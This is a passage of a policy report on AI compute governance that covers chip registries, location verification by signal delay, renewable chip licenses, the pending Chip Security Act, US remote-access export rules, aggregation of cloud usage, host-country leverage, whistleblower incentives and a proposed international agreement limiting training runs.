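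## Whether AI chips can be tracked after sale

Moving a training run to Malaysia changes which government has power over the data center, and splitting it among ten sites makes each site harder to notice. Neither changes how many chips the run needs or which companies can make them. The strangers who trained Covenant-72B together still each needed at least eight Nvidia B200s. Rules that apply to chips would therefore be harder to escape by moving work than rules that apply to places, if someone can track the chips after they leave the factory.

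### Who makes the chips

Chipmakers describe their processes in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number generally means a more advanced chip. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips below 14 nm in 2023. TSMC dominated production below 7 nm, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers.

Ansari cites three studies that assess China's progress differently. One calls Chinese chipmaking "generations behind" in key areas such as the most advanced lithography, another finds some Chinese chips close to recent Western designs, and a third puts self-sufficiency years or even decades away. All three could be right if China can make good chips only in small numbers.

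Purchases in 2026 suggest that China still relies on foreign suppliers. The lithography company ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from its less advanced chips. Chinese companies have also rushed to rent Nvidia chips abroad and paid smugglers' markups, which few would have done if equally good domestic chips had been plentiful. This evidence doesn't measure Chinese output directly, however, and demand for AI chips is so high that a country could make a lot of them and still want more.

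Strict controls may also reduce the concentration they depend on. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up innovation in the rival country, while lenient ones let evasion continue.

Bitcoin mining hardware also came from very few makers. The leading makers are Chinese, so Beijing could have limited the supply of new machines to miners everywhere, but it cut off electricity to the mines. The mining ban is therefore evidence only about enforcement at the sites where machines run, not through the hardware supply.

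### A registry of chips

A registry would give every advanced chip a unique number and record its owners and locations from manufacture to destruction. Ansari compares this to how nuclear inspectors account for uranium. If a company had bought 1,000 chips but could show only 700, it would have to explain what happened to the other 300.

Manufacturers already put serial numbers on servers, but nobody has to report later sales. Gigabyte could trace the restricted rack found in Shanghai only as far as its customer in Malaysia. If sales had to be registered, the customer would have had to record a transfer or keep claiming to own the rack. An official could have checked that claim in Malaysia without knowing anything about Shanghai.

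A chip registry is reliable only if its entries are honest or someone checks them. Researchers are studying whether tiny manufacturing irregularities could identify each chip, which would make it harder to pass one off as another. Customs records can already reveal suspicious trade patterns, such as a country suddenly importing far more chips than its data centers could use, but they cover shipments and can't be used to track individual chips.

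### Measuring location by signal delay

Most proposals for location verification use the time a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second. The signal has to go both ways, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

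300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km

In practice the chip is probably much closer. Light in optical fiber travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign the number. These delays make the chip seem farther away than it is. A chip in the right place may therefore fail the test because of a slow connection, but one that is too far away can't pass as long as its key stays secret.

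If a chip answered a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, that would show it was not in mainland China, because Singapore is almost 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so an answer to a server there would have to arrive within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China. Using several servers narrows the area further, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

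Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari summarizes, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is less than a third of the price of one 72-GPU Nvidia rack. The H100 already has protected hardware that could sign the answers.

The test shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. ByteDance's chips in Norway would have passed, because they were where Nscale said they were. Location verification can therefore help enforce rules on shipping chips, but enforcing rules on remote access still depends on data centers knowing their customers.

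If a chip stops responding, the authority knows only that it needs to investigate, because the owner may have smuggled the chip, switched it off for repairs or lost internet access.

### What companies have built

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that delay-based verification has been demonstrated on Nvidia H100s. Alphabet, Google's parent company, uses a similar method to protect its AI chips from theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

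Nvidia announced its system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance in different data centers. The system combines server data with signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. It also announced a team for national security and global intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring program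 to qualify as official partners.

Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, which puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in. Regulators would need to know how accurate the system is on ordinary connections and how often it wrongly flags a chip that hasn't moved.

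The system still covers only a small share of the world's AI compute. If all 100,000 GPUs were B200s, they would equal about 225,000 H100s, or 1.4 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by then. Nvidia's requirement applies to cloud companies, so it does little about servers that reach China through other kinds of buyers, and Nvidia can change it at any time.

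### Licenses that a chip has to renew

A registry or a location check can only alert an authority to a possible problem, while a renewable license would stop a chip from working normally if it wasn't renewed. The license would include an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. To continue, the owner would need a new code from the licensing authority, and the chip itself would check the code's digital signature.

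At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, an allowance for 90 days would be:

4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A smuggled chip would work until its allowance ran out. The authority could then refuse to issue a new code without finding the chip. Regulators could also add up the allowances of all a developer's chips to get an independent upper limit on the developer's training compute.

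The think tank RAND has described a licensing scheme in which a GPU drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. At that speed, the 3,200 H100s that could otherwise reach the European threshold in 90 days would need about 25 years. There is a commercial precedent in Intel's sale of processors with features that customers pay to unlock later.

Petrie's more detailed design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors, they would take up little of an H100:

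10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5 percent

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once engineers added protection against physical attacks. Nobody had built and tested this design when he wrote in April 2026. The H100 can count its own operations and verify its software, but Nvidia built these features for debugging and cloud security, not for use against the chip's owner.

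### Limits on connecting chips

Large training runs need chips and fast links between them. A proposal that grew out of a request for comment by US export officials would limit each chip's connections outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Companies could use chips freely in small groups but couldn't combine those groups into a supercomputer.

Low-communication training has made such a limit less useful. One gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second is far too slow for ordinary training of a model the size of Llama 3.1, but it is more than ten times the bandwidth DiLoCo needed in the simulation by Charles and colleagues.

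The size of the approved group might matter more than the speed between groups. At 16 bytes per parameter, the complete copy of Llama 3.1 that each group would have to hold for DiLoCo takes up:

405 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 terabytes, or the memory of about 81 H100s

A limit of eight chips per group would therefore cause more difficulty than a limit of 1,000. But scientists also connect large numbers of chips for climate models and other simulations. Ansari found no analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without disrupting this work.

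### Which measures are ready

The table gives Ansari's ratings. "Near-term" measures need engineering but no fundamental research. Measures that need research are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Measure | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of customs records | Reveal suspicious trade routes | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Reveal chips that an owner can't account for | Near-term |
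| Location by signal delay, using software | Confirm that a chip is near where it should be | Near-term |
| Location hardware that resists tampering | Do the same when the owner is hostile | Needs research |
| Renewable license | Slow or stop a chip without authorization | Needs research |
| Networking limits built into chips | Prevent large clusters | Speculative |

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss designs that companies haven't published. Nvidia's system has also become more important since April, so software-based location verification may now be closer to use than its rating suggests.

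Ansari cites an estimate that measures built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work had begun in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. Better distributed training and new chip plants in restricted countries weaken the leverage of today's chip suppliers by about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in his optimistic one. Governments might therefore lose the power to require licenses before the licenses are ready.

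### The Chip Security Act

Bill Foster, an American congressman and physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill to verify chips' locations and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsored, kept only the location verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

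Congress had not passed the Act as of 4 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. Supporters had tried to attach an earlier version to the previous year's defense bill, in an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025). In July 2026 the Act and two other chip measures became part of a planned amendment to this year's bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed all three for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to include them, and that Congress has passed the annual defense bill every year for more than half a century.

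The other two measures deal with sales. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls.

The Chip Security Act might not require any chip to report its location. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft (*Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*) accepted regular audits, certificates from American companies, location checks based on signal delay, or other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approved. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 also leaves the choice to the Department of Commerce. Rehman, a blogger with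 no legal background, quotes the text at length.

The March version would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of the law taking effect, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Companies would have to tell the department if the mechanism could no longer confirm that a chip had stayed out of restricted countries, or if there was evidence of tampering. The department would be allowed but not required to record every exported chip's location and user, which would amount to a registry.

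Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the law passed this month on those terms, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman thinks the chip industry's lobbying probably caused the longer deadlines. The deadlines could still change in the final text.

Enforcement would also require staff. Transformer describes the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls, as extremely short of resources. Automatic checks could help its investigators decide where to look, but the investigators would still have to follow up on each warning.

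### Chips already sold

The Act would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not cover chips that stay where they are. Nvidia could offer location software for many of them, but someone who has bought smuggled chips has no reason to install it.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about 200 times the number needed to reach the European threshold in 90 days. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, this stock will become less useful for competing with the leading companies, but it will still be large enough to train models above any fixed threshold.

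Owners can keep using old chips alongside new ones because the Google and Pluralis methods let faster and slower chips work on the same model. A tracking law that left out gaming cards, as export controls largely have, would do little about small models trained on those cards.

### Tampering

Ansari argues that chips don't need perfect protection against tampering, and that how much they need depends on who might attack them. For a company trying to avoid fees or reporting duties, the protection only has to make tampering cost more than obeying the rule. Signed software and other security features on current chips could provide much of this protection, although Nvidia didn't design them to withstand someone with physical access.

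A government with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip. But a training run needs thousands of chips, and defeating the protection on each one separately would be impractical. Ansari is more worried about sabotage during design or manufacturing, which could affect a whole production run. He recommends countering governments with hardware that shows signs of tampering, so that inspectors can detect it later.

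### Objections from chipmakers and governments

Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder how a chip works. This is a good answer for location verification, which reveals only a chip's approximate location, but data on how customers use their chips would be much more sensitive.

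The objection is stronger against renewable licenses, because a license that an authority can refuse to renew is a kill switch. Whoever issues the licenses could shut down a foreign company's computers during a trade dispute, and a fault in the licensing system could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

Chipmakers have also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview. They never put this in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker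 Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia has confirmed Fleet Intelligence could indicate a chip's country, but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

Two weeks later, the company decided to require the software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for checking which country a chip is in. Some of the bill's supporters also have commercial interests. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter backing it, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

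Foreign governments may be harder to persuade, since the United States would have power over computers on their territory. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which many proposals take as a model, works with the consent of member states and can't switch off their reactors. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve chip licenses, but nobody has worked out the details.

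Countries that dislike American control could also buy chips elsewhere once good alternatives exist, which would weaken the concentration of supply that makes tracking possible. A location check gives them less reason to switch than a license does, because the chip keeps running whatever the result of the check.

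## What can be enforced on cloud providers, owners and host countries

Location checks can't show who rents a chip, so a government that wants to stop arrangements like ByteDance's in Norway has to work through cloud companies, chip owners and host countries.

### Regulating through cloud companies

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries between themselves and AI developers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) explains that a provider would have up to four jobs: protecting the hardware and models in its care, keeping records of use, verifying customers' claims about their work, and sometimes cutting off customers who break the rules.

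Providers know how many chip-hours they bill, how much data passes between the machines and how much power the machines draw. They generally don't look at a customer's code or training data, but software can guess the type of work from these measurements. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work, and they are less accurate when a run is spread over several providers. Even at 95 percent accuracy, 1,000 climate simulations could set off 50 false alarms.

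American law has made little use of these records. Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The Department of Commerce drafted a rule on identity checks in January 2024 but had not finished it when the order was rescinded. The draft applies to American companies that offer computing power, whether or not they own the machines, so it would cover Vast.ai, and probably Overclock Labs for customers who use Akash Console. When someone rents on Akash with only a crypto wallet, the closest equivalent to a provider is the individual host, who may not be American.

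Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. It confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In May 2025, the bureau warned that supplying chips to a foreign data center could require a license if the supplier knew the chips would be used to train models for Chinese military or weapons purposes, but this did not affect ordinary commercial training.

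Besides the AI Overwatch Act, Congress has considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote access directly. The House passed it in January 2026. The bureau's November rule still relies on hardware licenses, which suggests that the bill had not become law by then.

Two members of the House introduced a milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). But a provider might be reluctant to report its best customer, which for Nscale was ByteDance's subsidiary.

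### What the remote-access rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips to have a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This applies wherever the data center is. If the data center starts serving such companies after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need a license too.

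Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 per H100

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

By the same calculation, ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway come to six times the threshold. Data centers that already provide this much compute have until about 17 February 2027 to get a license or risk losing access to future chips. That threat gives the United States influence over a Norwegian data center that it can't inspect, as long as the owner wants more Nvidia hardware.

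The rule therefore covers work that has moved abroad, but it has two large gaps. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for TikTok users. ByteDance could plausibly rent thousands of chips for that purpose, and the data center would then have to make sure nobody used them to train a language model.

The other gap is data centers below the threshold. A cluster of 750 H100s would take about 13 months to reach the European threshold, but a company that rented 750 in each of five data centers could reach it in 77 days. The rule adds together "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and replicate data as a unified whole. It isn't clear whether five data centers with different owners become linked because one customer trains a model across them. The license requirement depends on what the owners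 know, and they may not know about each other.

The rule is hard to apply to a marketplace that owns no machines, because the marketplace doesn't export or transfer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security faced a similar problem under an earlier rule, which it never enforced and has now repealed. The bureau recognized that different companies might own the building, own the chips and run the machines, and it told the owner of the chips to apply for authorization. On Akash, each host would have to apply. This gap matters little for now, because all the GPUs on Akash in June 2026 would together have been below the threshold even if every one had been an H100.

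The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how the rule counts linked sites together.

### Adding up use across providers

Seferis and Fist compare splitting a training run among cloud providers to splitting a bank deposit. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. A similar offense for compute would let prosecutors charge a developer who deliberately split a run, but someone would still have to notice the split.

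The obvious remedy is to add up each customer's use:

total FLOP = sum over all providers of (chips × seconds × FLOP per second)

Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold. The right fraction depends on the number of providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training. If a developer splits a run among nine of them, at least one must do at least 11 percent of the work. A warning at 10 percent would therefore catch any run that reaches the threshold, however the developer divided it.

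With 50 providers, the warning would have to come at 2 percent of the threshold, which under the European rule is only 64 H100s for 90 days. Many startups and universities rent that much, so a regulator would receive a lot of reports on harmless work and would need to combine them to find the few that matter. Newer cloud companies such as Nscale and Megaspeed make the higher number of providers more realistic.

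Combining reports requires knowing which accounts belong to the same owner. ByteDance and Alibaba both used Singapore subsidiaries with different names, so customer names would not be enough. Providers would have to identify each customer's ultimate owner and use the same identifier for all of that owner's subsidiaries. Seferis and Fist suggest sending a central body coded identifiers instead of names, which would also keep cloud companies from learning about their rivals' customers.

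The regulator also has to decide whether several jobs are parts of one run, since a company may be training several unrelated models. If the developer trains in stages, it has to move the unfinished model from one provider to the next. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, that means transferring at least 810 gigabytes, which a provider could notice. Transfers between sites that train at the same time are harder to notice. In the Covenant-72B run, each participant uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of 13 megabits per second, which would be easy to miss in a data center's normal traffic.

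Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible. They count the method as a success if it forces an evader to spend three years or more on a training run that would normally take about 100 days, even if some evaders are never caught. They also assume that providers share data, which happens only partly today, and they identify international coordination as the main obstacle. The experiments they cite on training across several sites used models of up to a billion parameters, much smaller than Covenant-72B.

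Adding up each customer's use would directly address the splitting of workloads, if it worked, but it would cover foreign data centers only if they took part. Leases on Akash are public, but a customer could still avoid the count by opening more accounts, because nothing on the blockchain connects the accounts to each other.

### Host countries

A country can cut power to a data center on its territory, refuse it a building permit or send in inspectors. Kazakhstan used its control of electricity against Bitcoin miners who had just arrived from China. An AI data center is even easier to pressure than a Bitcoin mine because it costs more and is harder to move.

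Local governments in the United States have shown that they can use planning powers quickly. Virginia's Loudoun County, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*. A month later, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium. But a pause on new applications doesn't affect what existing data centers do, and planning officials normally deal with land, water and power, not with who rents the chips.

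Permit rules can also have thresholds that a developer can stay below. DCD's *Curtis Hall proposes temporary 49.9MW gas power plant* describes a plant for a Cardiff data center campus with a capacity just under the level that requires the Welsh government's approval. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip:

49.9 megawatts / 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 33,000 chips

A run at the European threshold would need about a tenth as many H100s and draw only about 5 megawatts. Power permits can reveal sites for the largest models, but not every site that could train a model the AI Act covers.

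Governments also have strong reasons to attract data centers. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026) reviews British policy, which includes AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps with planning and power. The US government is considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. A country that turns away Chinese customers loses rent and investment, while much of the benefit goes to the United States. Chinese provinces faced a similar problem with the ban on cryptocurrency mining, and some appear to have let miners return.

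The United States can change this calculation because it controls the supply of chips. In 2024 it created a program to speed up exports to approved foreign data centers. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give details of their customers, and that the host government had to promise to keep the technology secure. Under the November rule, the United States may also respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in its export control system.

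These threats should work best on countries that need American chips and have no alternative. But the November rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States from its new license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore need a license for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can buy without one. Governments in the region could reasonably see this as industrial policy, which may make them less willing to help with enforcement.

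A cooperative host country closes off one destination for relocated work. It can do less about work split across sites, because it can monitor only the sites on its own territory, and almost nothing about a marketplace whose computers are spread across many countries.

### Insiders and payments

Much of what the public knows about offshore training came from people who talked or leaked documents. Governments could encourage more people to come forward.

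*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for governments to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. Each should be able to produce evidence of a violation even if the others fail.

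Baker and colleagues expect the hardware methods to be possible to evade until researchers solve several technical problems. Whistleblower programs could start much sooner, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. As an illustration, suppose each of *n* insiders has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others:

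chance of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^n

If each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting a secret training run, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent with 10 insiders and 63 percent with 100. A large run needs engineers, data center staff, suppliers and accountants, so it is harder to keep secret than a small one. But insiders don't decide independently, and if the project belongs to a government that punishes informants, all 100 may keep quiet. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state.

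The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would pay people who report export control violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fine. If the fine equaled the value of the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say reached China in April and May 2025, the informant would receive at least $51 million. That might persuade a warehouse manager in Malaysia to report a violation. However, the reward depends on collecting the fine, which is difficult if the company has no American assets or its owners have fled. The bill is not among the three chip measures in the planned amendment to the defense bill.

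Whistleblowers are useful against all three escape routes because they can report a foreign data center or a split training run that no single provider would recognize. They are hardly needed for open projects such as Covenant-72B, because an investigator can join those directly.

Payments are another source of evidence. Apex's $2.12 billion deposit with Megaspeed is too large to pay in cash, and banks already have to identify their customers and report suspicious transfers. By tracing payments, investigators can connect subsidiaries and providers that look unrelated in cloud records.

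Cryptocurrency makes it harder, but not impossible, to identify customers. Akash's payments are public, and customers who buy tokens on a regulated exchange normally have to identify themselves. It is difficult to move the roughly $19 million needed for a training run at the European threshold without leaving a trace, but a customer who spends a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning would not stand out.

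### Inspections and the proposed international agreement

Inspectors can check whether a tip is true. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the most demanding version of this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops AI from advancing toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks.

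The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power data, informants and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) to look for undeclared chips.

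Short-notice inspections work fairly well for finding AI hardware, because an owner can't easily remove hundreds of liquid-cooled racks overnight when each weighs more than a ton. But an owner can stop a training run, delete the records and load something harmless within minutes. This is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites, at least at first. Baker and colleagues note that governments can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which discourages owners from turning inspectors away.

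The 16-chip limit is much stricter than the rules now in force, yet developers could still split a run. At the speeds assumed earlier, reaching 10^24 FLOP in 90 days takes:

10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 320 H100s, or 20 groups of 16

Each group would have enough memory to train a model with about 80 billion parameters, and methods like DiLoCo would let the groups work together over the internet.

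In the Covenant-72B training run, a participant with eight B200s had about 18 H100-equivalents, just over the limit. Seven B200s would have been just under it. The 330 contributor machines in the Pluralis-8B run were mostly consumer computers far below the limit, but together they used three times as much compute as the agreement would allow without approval. Pluralis advertised its run publicly, whereas a secret project would have had to recruit hundreds of people without any of them reporting it.

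Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that aims to prevent relocation by including almost every country. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped the banned work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members would share access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and countries that stayed out could face sanctions. These terms could make host countries less likely to compete for banned work, but only if the United States and China both wanted the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

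The proposal also restricts research, because better algorithms could produce more dangerous models without more compute. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, risking leaks of sensitive information and opening some paths to authoritarian control. These drawbacks are easier to justify if one shares their view that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

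### Does governing AI mean governing all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks governing AI would mean controlling computing in general, because AI uses the same kinds of chips, networks, data and software as everything else people do with computers.

Scher and colleagues' plan partly supports him. To enforce a low limit on training, they would restrict certain kinds of research and anyone with more than two eight-GPU servers. Even these restrictions would not stop people from combining gaming cards.

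The usual reply is that oversight aimed at the largest runs can miss some computers, as long as the unmonitored chips are too few for one of those runs. The table shows how many H100s different runs would need if they lasted 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, and what share that is of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Run | H100s needed | Share of world AI compute |
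|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' ban (10^24 FLOP) | 320 | 0.002% |
| European threshold (10^25 FLOP) | 3,200 | 0.02% |
| Californian threshold (10^26 FLOP) | 32,000 | 0.2% |
| Largest current run (about 5 × 10^27 FLOP) | 1.6 million | 10% |

Monitoring a little over 90 percent of the chips would be enough for the largest runs. Heim and Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that there were around a dozen owners. If that is still true, such monitoring seems realistic. Mueller's objection is weak here, because a government can monitor a dozen companies without controlling computing in general.

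At the European threshold, the same approach would have to cover 99.98 percent of the chips. 3,200 H100s cost about $100 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. Many companies, universities and governments could therefore own that many, and far more could rent them. Mueller is closer to right about these smaller runs. The AI Act avoids part of the problem by regulating the companies that sell models in Europe, whoever owns the chips.

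The number of owners can also change quickly. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs within three years of its founding. American inspectors can't reach the chips smuggled to China, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100-equivalents. The owners of those chips would have to pool all of them for about seven months to match the largest current training run.
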